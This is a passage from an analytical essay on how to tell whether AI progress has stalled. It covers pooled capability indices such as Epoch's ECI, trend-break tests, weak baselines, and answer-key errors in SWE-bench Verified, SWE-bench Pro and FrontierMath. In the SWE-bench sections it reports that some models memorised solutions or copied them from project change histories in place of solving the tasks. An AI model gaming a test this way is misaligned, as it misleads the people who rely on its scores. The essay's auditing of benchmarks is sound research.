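Capability rises by one unit each time. The record on the old test gains about seven points, then three, then one, while the record on the new test gains 15, 23 and 23. Someone who followed only the old test would conclude that progress was stalling, but might think it had sped up if they followed only the new one.

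Scores from models that have taken both tests can be used to put the two tests on a single scale. Suppose A took both, but D took only the new one. A's scores put it two units above the old test's difficulty and two units below the new test's, so the new test is four units harder. D's 73% puts it one unit above the new test's difficulty, and therefore five units above the old test's.

With real data, the slopes are also unknown and the scores are noisy, so a program adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. The scores determine only relative positions, because adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

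They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out any model with fewer than four scores. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that pace, the top score would rise from 10% to 90% in two years on a benchmark with a slope of 4, and in eight years on one with a slope of 1.

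The ECI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

### How little near-ceiling scores reveal

The old test's scores imply steady progress only if the logistic formula is right. Ho and colleagues also tried a version in which the score rises linearly with capability up to 100%, and it predicted the real scores about equally well. Under that version, the moves from 88% to 95%, 98% and 99% would be smaller and smaller gains in capability. We need the new test to tell steady progress from a slowdown, because its scores are in the middle of the range, where both versions imply large gains.

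Scores near the ceiling also measure capability less precisely. With a slope of 1, the standard error of a capability estimate from a test with *n* questions is roughly 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share answered correctly. If each test has 500 questions, the standard error for model C is 0.09 units on the new test, where it scores 50%, and 0.34 units on the old one. For model D on the old test, it is 0.55 units, more than half the real difference between C and D.

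Wrong labels can create a false slowdown. Suppose they lower the old test's ceiling to 97%, but the program assumes 100%. If the old test were the only evidence, the four models' estimated capabilities would be 1.8, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.3, although their real capabilities rise in equal steps. Epoch's adjustment for known errors can't correct for unknown ones. Scores on harder tests can correct the estimates if the same models have taken those tests.

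Scores close to zero have a similar weakness. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

### Fitting one line or two

Once every model has a capability score, the running maximum gives a SOTA curve for AI models in general. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI tested whether this curve had changed pace by comparing a single straight line with two joined ones:

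*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* · max(0, *t* − *τ*)

The slope is *b* before the date *τ* and *b* + *c* after it. A program tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared the two fits using the AIC and the related Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which both penalise extra parameters.

The data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record when they came out.

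| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Epoch describes this as a 90% acceleration, although the fitted slopes give 85%. It found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, with a break in October 2024.

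The two-line model had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for the single line. With only 17 points, the usual small-sample correction reduces that gap from 5.2 to about 2.7, which still favours a break but much less strongly. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-line model had the lower AIC in 90% of cases.

The slower pace before the break depends on six records, and the three oldest are very uncertain, with intervals 27 to 33 points wide. On Epoch's central estimates, the record rose from 104 in December 2021 to 126 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year. It then gained less than two points in the 13 months after GPT-4 came out. So the index may have been rising quickly except for a one-year pause, in which case "acceleration" would be a misleading name for the recovery. Epoch says its conclusions change little if it excludes models from before 2023, but GPT-4's long lead then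 makes up most of the slow period.

### Checking for false alarms

A method that searches for the most likely bend in a trend will sometimes find one in noise. To measure how often, Ho and colleagues generated artificial histories in which capability rose at a constant pace, gave each model simulated scores on some of the benchmarks, and ran their detection method on those scores. It falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of these histories on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

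In simulations where the pace of progress doubled, the method detected the change within two or three months under moderate noise. But if we initially put the chance of a doubling at 20%, an alarm would raise it only to about 40%, even if the method caught every real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

On the real data, they found a break in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just short of their detection threshold of 2. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. These results don't independently confirm Epoch's later analysis, since both use largely the same scores.

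The simulations tested only for accelerations. A slowdown would be harder to detect with a line fitted to record-setting models, because there would be fewer records. If progress stopped, there would be no new points, and the fitted line would keep its old slope. One remedy is to forward-fill the record, repeating it each day until a new one is set, so that a plateau adds data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes this among four ways of preparing the data. Another draws a straight line between consecutive records, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. Epoch's main conclusions were the same with all four.

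That report also tested how well curves predicted later data, a tougher test than closeness of fit. Epoch took eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each one to the data up to a cut-off date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process.

The straight line did worse on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best statistical model across these three used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and another for all other AI models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the data don't show whether the pace jumped or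 rose gradually.

A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, which is based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch says developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

### The index up to November 2026

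Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The record among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year up to February 2025, when Epoch's series for them ends.

| Release date | Record holder | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
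| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

By 1 September, Claude Fable 5 had held the record for 12 weeks and was nearly three points below the trend line, which could have been taken for the start of a slowdown. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 174. The September trend line reaches about 168 by mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so the new record is at the very top of the expected range.

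Scores on older tests such as MMLU had little room left to rise during these years, while the record on the pooled index kept climbing. This is good evidence that the older tests' curves did not flatten because of a general slowdown, at least in the skills the index covers.

Index values can change after they are published, unlike scores on a single test. Epoch AI refits its statistical model as new results arrive, and each new score can shift the estimated difficulty of a benchmark and the estimated capability of every AI model tested on it. In the table with data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 and GPT-5.2 had 152.0. By September 2026, their values were 153.1 and 153.3, which reversed their order. The values of weak older models with few scores changed much more. Cerebras-GPT-13B, for example, rose from 73 to 82.

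Epoch has also changed the index's statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A score from one edition may therefore not be exactly comparable with a trend fitted to another, and such revisions could account for part of the six-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and the September trend line.

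### One number for many skills

A single capability score works best if models that are better at one thing are also better at everything else, which is roughly true. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, which separates models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from the rest.

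A slowdown could affect some skills and not others. If models kept improving at coding while their understanding of images stalled, the index could keep rising, at a rate that depended on how many coding tests it contained. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures that show an acceleration focus on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used to build reasoning models. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up.

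Ho and colleagues tested whether their result depended on the choice of benchmarks by dropping random subsets 100 times. The annual improvement stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the runs. This makes it unlikely that a few unusual tests produced the trend, but it can't rule out a bias that most of the tests share. If a collection is mostly mathematics and reasoning, nearly every random subset will be too. In a reply to readers of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an Epoch AI staff member said the organization planned to let people choose their own subset of benchmarks. Grouping the tests by skill would make this a more useful check than dropping them at random.

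Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would raise the index more than it raises general ability. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that at least one large developer had reported with benchmarks that none had reported. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. With nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

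### Does the scale have equal steps?

*General capability*, a critical essay, compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. It argues that the size of a step on the ECI likewise comes from modelling assumptions. It adds that benchmarks are partly a product of the models they measure, and cites the 2024 acceleration as an example.

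The objection about step size is correct and applies to any claim about speed. Ho and colleagues found that an exponential function of capability predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, with each gain of 0.55 capability units multiplying the horizon by about 7.6. The same history is therefore a straight line in capability units and a steeply accelerating curve in hours, and neither scale is more correct than the other.

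A sudden break is less vulnerable to this objection than a gradual acceleration. A smooth stretch of the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, whereas a gradual bend can disappear on another scale. But the data aren't yet enough to establish that the change in 2024 was sudden, and Ho and colleagues note in their summary of the paper that real accelerations may be more continuous than the single break they tested for.

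People's impressions are no more reliable as a guide to whether progress has slowed. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0 units and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.6, yet many people were less impressed by the later step. Ho and colleagues suggest that it felt smaller because many models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they warn that their estimate for GPT-3 rests on sparse data.

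Some readers accept the acceleration but doubt that it will last. Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, argues that companies have been scaling up expensive new training methods from a very low starting point, which would give a temporary boost. He also says the acceleration can't be a sign of AI speeding up its own development, because it began at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have been speeding up researchers' work. The November record was above the index's 14-point trend, but if he is right, the index should eventually fall below that trend as the new methods become too expensive to scale at the same rate.

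## Re-running old methods and auditing test sets

Every curve discussed so far, pooled or single, relies on published scores and the answer keys used to compute them. If researchers test newer methods under better conditions than older ones, the record can rise even when the new ideas contribute nothing. Researchers can check for this by re-running old and new methods under the same conditions. Errors in an answer key can also stop the record from rising while models are still improving, and researchers can find these errors by examining the problems one at a time.

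### How weak baselines produce gains

A paper on a new method usually compares it with an older one, called the baseline. Researchers have good reason to tune their own method carefully and much less reason to tune the baseline. Suppose an old method scores 60 with its default settings and 70 after careful tuning. Three teams each tune a new method and run the old one more or less as it comes:

| Team | Old method, as the team ran it | New method | Claimed gain | Compared with the tuned old method |
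|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 66 | +6 | −4 |
| B | 61 | 68 | +7 | −2 |
| C | 59 | 67 | +8 | −3 |

All three teams report an improvement. On a large enough test set, all three are also statistically significant, because a significance test only compares the new method with the baseline used.

If somebody published the score of 70, the SOTA curve is flat, and only people who read the papers without plotting the curve will think there has been progress. If nobody published it, or the archive doesn't include it, the curve rises from 60 to 66 and then to 68.

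### Three fields that progressed less than they claimed

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) found no upward trend in scores over a decade of claimed gains in text retrieval, where a system ranks the documents in a collection by their relevance to a query. They gathered scores from papers at two leading conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008, that used collections from TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, but their baselines often scored below the median system in the original TREC evaluation. Only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic TREC entry.

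That study surveyed published scores, while *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?* (2009), by the same team, tested five publicly available search systems in 17 configurations on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005. Raw scores from different years aren't comparable because some collections are harder than others, but running the same systems on every collection provides a common baseline. If TREC entries had been improving, later entries should have beaten these systems by wider margins than earlier ones did. The margins didn't grow for either the median or the best entries.

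It is less clear why retrieval stalled. Researchers later compared ranking methods with human performance, found the two about equal, and concluded that little room for improvement was left. If they were right, the plateau was closer to saturation than to technical stagnation. Others argued that real gains in one family of methods had gone unnoticed, and tested those methods on 13 standard collections to support their argument.

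In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 neural-network recommender systems from leading conferences, using the original code and data. Recommender systems predict what a user will want to buy, watch or read. Only seven could be reproduced with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often outperformed six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

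In an extended version, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), the team reproduced 12 neural methods published between 2015 and 2018 and found that simpler methods could outperform 11 of them. They wrote that the field had reached "a certain level of stagnation".

In metric learning, a network learns to place similar images close together, so that a photograph of a bird ends up near others of the same species. Papers often claimed more than twice the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), by Musgrave and colleagues, traces much of this claimed improvement to unequal conditions. For instance, a 2017 paper used the ResNet50 network, while its competitors had used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 48.7% on a standard set of bird photographs and GoogleNet scored 41.1%. Many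 teams also had no separate validation data, and they checked accuracy on the test set during training and reported the best value.

Musgrave and colleagues tested about a dozen methods with the same network, image preparation and automated search for good settings, and kept the test set out of that search. On photographs of birds, a method from 2006 scored 68.1% and the best newer one scored 67.7%. On photographs of cars, the best newer methods were about four points ahead. The researchers called the real improvements marginal at best.

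The published metric-learning curve rose, and much of that rise was useful because a complete system with a better network finds more of the right bird images. But the papers were about new training methods, and those methods had nearly stopped improving. A SOTA curve can't show this because it records the score of the whole system.

Re-runs can also unfairly favor the old methods, because a researcher who suspects stagnation may tune them harder than the new ones. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the simple methods themselves and kept the published settings for the neural ones. This seems reasonable, since the inventors of each neural method had already tuned it on the same data. The 11 methods they couldn't reproduce are a bigger gap in the comparison, because nobody knows how those would have performed.

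### Re-running current models

None of these three older studies covers today's language models. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model under equal conditions, but they can retest it under different ones. The Decoder's article *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes such tests by Epoch AI. Scores depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls how it works through a task. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

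The company that hosts a model can matter even more. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, a model that anyone can download, through 15 providers on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. It scored around 80% with two providers but below 40% with two others, because of faults such as cut-off answers and length limits lower than advertised.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose by six points in the half-year before February 2026, about half as much as GPT-5's score could change with a different scaffold. A developer can therefore set a record by improving the scaffold without changing the model. That is still progress for a user who gets both, but on a curve labelled with model names it looks like an improvement in the models.

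### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Even methods tested under equal conditions may be tuned to one particular test set. By 2018, researchers had spent years choosing the models that did best on the test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) suspected that this had inflated the scores. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, they built a new test set as close to the original as they could make it, and accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of models.

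A year later, the team repeated the study with more models and added ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports accuracy drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

The order of the models stayed almost exactly the same on the new test, and the better ones lost less accuracy. If the record-setting models had merely learned the quirks of the old test, the newest ones should have lost the most and the ranking should have changed. Accuracy on the new test rose linearly with accuracy on the old one, with a slope of 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Two models that were five points apart on the old CIFAR-10 test were therefore about 8.5 points apart on the new one.

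So the gains were not an artifact of years of test-set reuse. Recht and colleagues instead attributed the drops to image classifiers' sensitivity to small, natural changes in the data, which makes their absolute scores unreliable.

The slope for CIFAR-10 is also relevant to plateaus. The best models were already close to 100% accuracy on the old test, so their gains looked small, but the same gains were 70% larger on slightly harder images.

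This is good evidence for two image tests, but it doesn't necessarily apply to language models, which may have been trained on the test problems and their solutions.

### How wrong answers hide a ceiling

Suppose the record on a test is 92%, which appears to leave 8 points to gain. If an audit then finds that 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score 94%, so only about 2 points are left.

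The figure of 2 points is approximate because the record-holder may have matched some of the wrong answers. If it matched ten, it got 910 of the 940 sound questions right and could still gain 30 more, or 3 points.

Auditing only a sample adds further uncertainty. If the auditors checked 300 questions at random and found 18 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the whole test's error rate would run from about 4% to 9%. If the true rate is 4%, half of the apparent headroom is real, but if it is 9%, the record is already above the ceiling. Neither the scores nor a saturation index calculated from them would reveal any of this.

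### SWE-bench Verified and the 138 hardest problems

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects and has it change the code to resolve them. Each change is checked with hidden tests taken from the project's own fix, but some of these tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers checking each one, and in August 2024 published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

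Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, when the record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

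They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a working solution fails if it uses a different name. In another 26, the tests checked for things not mentioned in the description. For example, one problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs. The remaining seven had other faults.

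The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined the problems that o3 kept failing, and faulty tests are one cause of such failures. If 59.4% of all 500 problems were this badly broken, no model should have scored much above 41%, yet the record was 80.9%. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because nobody checked the other 362. o3 had consistently solved those, so few of them can have tests that reject correct solutions, but they could still have tests that accept wrong ones.

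If no model could pass any of the 82, the maximum score would be 83.6%. A record of 80.9% would then be 2.7 points below the maximum instead of 19.1, and the slowdown would look much more like saturation than technical stagnation.

In practice, models can get past this ceiling. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name.

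OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the test. Each model could reproduce the official fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the identification number.

Faulty tests lower scores on this benchmark, while memorised solutions raise them. OpenAI concluded that further gains mostly reflected how much of the test was in a model's training data, so it stopped reporting its own scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI is not a neutral auditor, because it sells coding models that compete on these leaderboards. However, it also made the benchmark it criticised, and it published examples that others can check.

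### SWE-bench Pro

The recommendation didn't last. Models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that test too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which used a different way of choosing problems. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for every task and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five software engineers reviewed the flagged tasks separately.

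The agents and the researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI rounds these figures to about 30%. Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, they are percentages of the whole test. They would be too low if the filter missed some broken tasks.

Models had already reached 80.3%, above the ceiling of about 70% that the share of broken tasks seems to imply. Part of the explanation is that OpenAI also counts a task as broken if its tests are so lenient that an incomplete solution passes. This group made up 4.1% of the tasks in the agent review and 9.4% in the engineers' review. Excluding it leaves 23% to 25% of the tasks broken, which would put the ceiling at 75% to 77%. The best model must therefore have passed at least a few dozen tasks whose tests were supposedly too strict or whose instructions were missing or misleading. It may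 have guessed what the tests required, or memorized it.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer's audit of the whole set, provides some independent support for the lower figure. It reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, because they are ambiguous or their tests require details such as exact class names. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had meanwhile dropped the benchmark because, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

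### FrontierMath before and after correction

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, which runs the test, reported that the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems when it launched. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. OpenAI funded the benchmark and can see most of the problems and many of the solutions.

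OpenAI claimed a score of more than 25% for o3 in December 2024, but Epoch AI's own run the following April gave about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. The two scores are hard to compare because both the model and the set of problems had changed by then.

In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI later tried to estimate what share of the problems the models of the time could solve. It ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times and counted every problem solved at least once. The count grew more and more slowly and seemed to be approaching a limit below 50%. Adding every run of every other model brought the total to 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that the models would solve less than 70% even with unlimited runs, which looked like a limit on their ability.

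The answer key turned out to be a large part of the problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
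|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Because this review covered the whole collection, we can use the 42% to estimate the highest achievable score. If a perfect system matched the answer key on none of the faulty problems, it would have scored about 57% on the old Tiers 1–3. OpenAI had reported 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro, which would have left about 5 points of room for improvement instead of the apparent 48 or so.

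The best evidence for the effect of the correction comes from models with scores on both versions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 17% on the old Tier 4 in its highest ordinary setting. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists a score of 32% for the same model on the corrected version, nearly double. The correction may not account for the whole difference, because the settings may not have been identical and, with fewer than 50 problems, each score has a standard error of five to seven points.

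Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the corrected version of FrontierMath, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% and 38% on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The two sets of scores shouldn't be plotted on one curve, because an unknown part of the gain (37 points on Tiers 1–3 and 50 on Tier 4) comes from the corrected answer key.

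Bogaart and colleagues add that the ranking of the models barely changed, although all scores rose. Recht and colleagues had found a similarly stable ranking with their new images. In both cases, the old test ranked the models well but gave a poor estimate of how much they could still improve.

OpenAI's access to the problems could have distorted the ranking, so Epoch AI checked for this by withholding some problems and solutions. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Neither difference was statistically significant.

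The best score on the corrected Tier 4 is now 100%, so any plateau from here on is saturation. The perfect score also suggests that few errors remain in the Tier 4 answer key, since a model would have to reproduce any wrong answer to get full marks. Epoch AI has since moved on to unsolved problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces 68 questions that were all still open in August 2026. Solutions will eventually enter training data, but Epoch AI can then exclude any problem solved before a model's training ended.

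## Working out why a particular curve is flat

To find out why a single curve is flat, we can combine the dates of its records with how many attempts were made, an estimate of the ceiling and results on similar tests. An invented benchmark shows how much the answer depends on the number of attempts. For three years, researchers made 60 attempts a year on it and set three records a year. In the next two years, they made five attempts a year and set no records.

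### Counting by years and by attempts

We can calculate how likely this gap would be if methods had kept improving as before by using the Poisson model, which describes events that occur at random at a steady average rate. Take a period in which we expect *λ* records and divide it into *m* short intervals, each with a chance of *λ*/*m* of containing a record. The chance that all the intervals are empty is (1 − *λ*/*m*)^*m*, which approaches e^(−*λ*) as the intervals get shorter.

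At the earlier rate of three records a year, two years should have produced an average of six records, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−6), or 0.25%. But the benchmark received only ten attempts in those two years. Earlier, 60 attempts a year produced three records, so each attempt had a 5% chance of setting one. At that rate, ten attempts should produce an average of 0.5 records, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.5), or 61%.

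The data show that researchers lost interest in the benchmark, although the calendar test classifies the flat curve as a stall in methods. With so few people trying, we should expect a two-year gap between improvements.

Methods may also have stalled, but ten attempts are too few to tell. The chance of going without a new record falls below 5% only when we would expect at least three records, which here means 60 failed attempts, or 12 years at five attempts a year.

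Now suppose researchers had kept making 60 attempts a year. Both ways of counting then give six expected records and a 0.25% chance of none. Lost interest no longer explains the plateau and luck is unlikely to, which leaves the ceiling or a stall in methods.

### What the Poisson model assumes

The calculation by attempts depends on four assumptions:

- Every attempt has the same chance of setting a record, whoever makes it and whenever.
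- One attempt's success doesn't affect the chances of the next.
- We know the old rate exactly.
- We have counted the failed attempts as well as the successful ones.

The old rate is the easiest to deal with. We estimated it from only nine records, so it could be well off, but we can avoid estimating it by looking at where those records fell. If nothing changed, each record was equally likely to fall anywhere in the 300 attempts, so the chance that all nine fell in the first 180 is (180/300)^9, or 1.0%. That is four times the Poisson figure but still low. With only ten later attempts, the same method gives (180/190)^9, or 61%, as before.

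A constant chance per attempt is harder to justify, because records usually get harder to beat. If attempts were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the chance that 120 attempts would all fail to set a record after the first 180 would be 60%, but three records in each of the first three years would be unlikely. Records also tend to come in clusters, which makes long gaps more common than the Poisson model predicts.

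Unpublished failures can reverse the diagnosis. Suppose teams made 60 attempts a year throughout but published only five a year once they stopped beating the record. The published results would then suggest that teams had lost interest, when methods had actually stalled. Contests that log every entry avoid this problem.

### When the strong groups leave

Some groups are much likelier than others to set records, so the chance of a new record depends on who is still trying. Suppose strong groups used to make 20 of the 60 attempts each year and set a record in 14% of them, while weaker groups made the other 40 and set a record in 0.5%. Together they would average 2.8 + 0.2 = 3 records a year, as before. The table compares the chance of a two-year gap calculated from the average rate with the chance calculated from each group's own rate.

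| Who attempts the benchmark during the plateau | Attempts in two years | Chance of no record, average rate | Chance of no record, groups' own rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same mix as before | 120 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Weaker groups only, in greater numbers | 120 | 0.25% | 55% |
| Strong groups only, as active as before | 40 | 14% | 0.4% |
| A few weaker groups | 10 | 61% | 95% |
| A few strong groups | 10 | 61% | 25% |

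If strong groups leave and weaker ones replace them, the total number of attempts stays the same, so the simple test indicates a stall when the real cause is that the teams capable of setting a record have lost interest. If only the weaker groups leave, the simple test shows nothing unusual, even though the strong groups have made 40 attempts in a row without a record, when five or six records would be expected.

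In principle, counting attempts separately for each group would correct this, but nine records are too few to estimate several groups' rates precisely.

### Adding the ceiling

The number of attempts alone can't distinguish a ceiling from a technical stall. Suppose that, in the earlier case where the same groups kept making 60 attempts a year, auditors check a random sample of 300 of the benchmark's answers and find 3% of them wrong. The ceiling would then be about 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 94% to 98%.

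If the record is 96%, it may already be at the ceiling, and saturation is the best explanation for the flat curve. At 70%, at least 24 points remain, and technical stagnation is much more likely. A record of 90% is harder to classify because four to eight points remain, but the unsolved problems are probably the hardest ones. We should therefore expect new records to become rarer even before results reach the ceiling.

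The spread of the top scores does little to explain why a curve is flat, since scores can bunch together well below a ceiling. It does help us judge whether a tiny new record has really ended a plateau, since a gain smaller than the measurement error could be luck.

If successive models score about the same on one test but keep improving on a harder test of the same skill, a general stall in methods is unlikely. Pooled indices suggest that this happened when scores on older language tests flattened.

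### Dating the start of a plateau

Change-point detection looks for the date when the behaviour of a series most likely changed, as in the search for a bend in Epoch's pooled index. For records, the simplest version fits two rates instead of two slopes, one before the change and one after. It picks the date that makes the observed records most probable and compares this fit with a single constant rate.

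On the invented benchmark with 120 flat attempts, the best-fitting rates are 5% before the change and zero after it, and the best-fitting single rate is 9/300, or 3%. Allowing for a change makes the observed records about 99 times as probable as a single rate does, which is (5/3)^9. With only ten flat attempts, it makes them 1.6 times as probable, which is hardly any evidence of a change.

These ratios are too high because the program chose the best of many dates. We can allow for this by simulating histories with no change and seeing how often the search produces a ratio as high. Ho and colleagues ran such simulations for their pooled index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They call their detection method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for checking data repeatedly as it arrives.

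The estimated date is also less precise than it looks. The program will place the change at the last record, but the stall may have begun later. At the old rate of three records a year, there is a 5% chance of going a full year without one, so the stall could have begun up to about a year after the last record.

We can run the same search on the number of attempts to see whether they fell before or after the records stopped.

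Most benchmarks have too few records for this kind of analysis. Erdil and Sevilla tried hidden Markov models, which assume that a series switches between unseen states such as slow and fast progress. A simple regression did at least as well. Even among their 25 speedrunning series, each with 50 or more records, only a few showed a clear break in the trend and none showed two. Their regression for the time between records needed about 15 records per series, more than any machine-learning benchmark in their data had.

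As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a change-point analysis of individual benchmark curves. Published work covers broader measures. Ho and colleagues analysed pooled scores, and Ge and colleagues estimated when growth in METR's time horizons would pass its midpoint. Their estimate doesn't test for a plateau, because their model assumes that progress will level off unless a major breakthrough occurs. Because their data included so few AI models, they also measured the error of their fits only on the data they had fitted.

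### Estimating the chance that a plateau will end

The same survival methods that suit tests that models haven't yet beaten also suit plateaus, where the event is the next record. The central quantity is the hazard, which *Spectral Survival Analysis* (2025) explains as the rate at which events occur. For a plateau that has lasted two years, the hazard is the rate at which two-year-old plateaus end.

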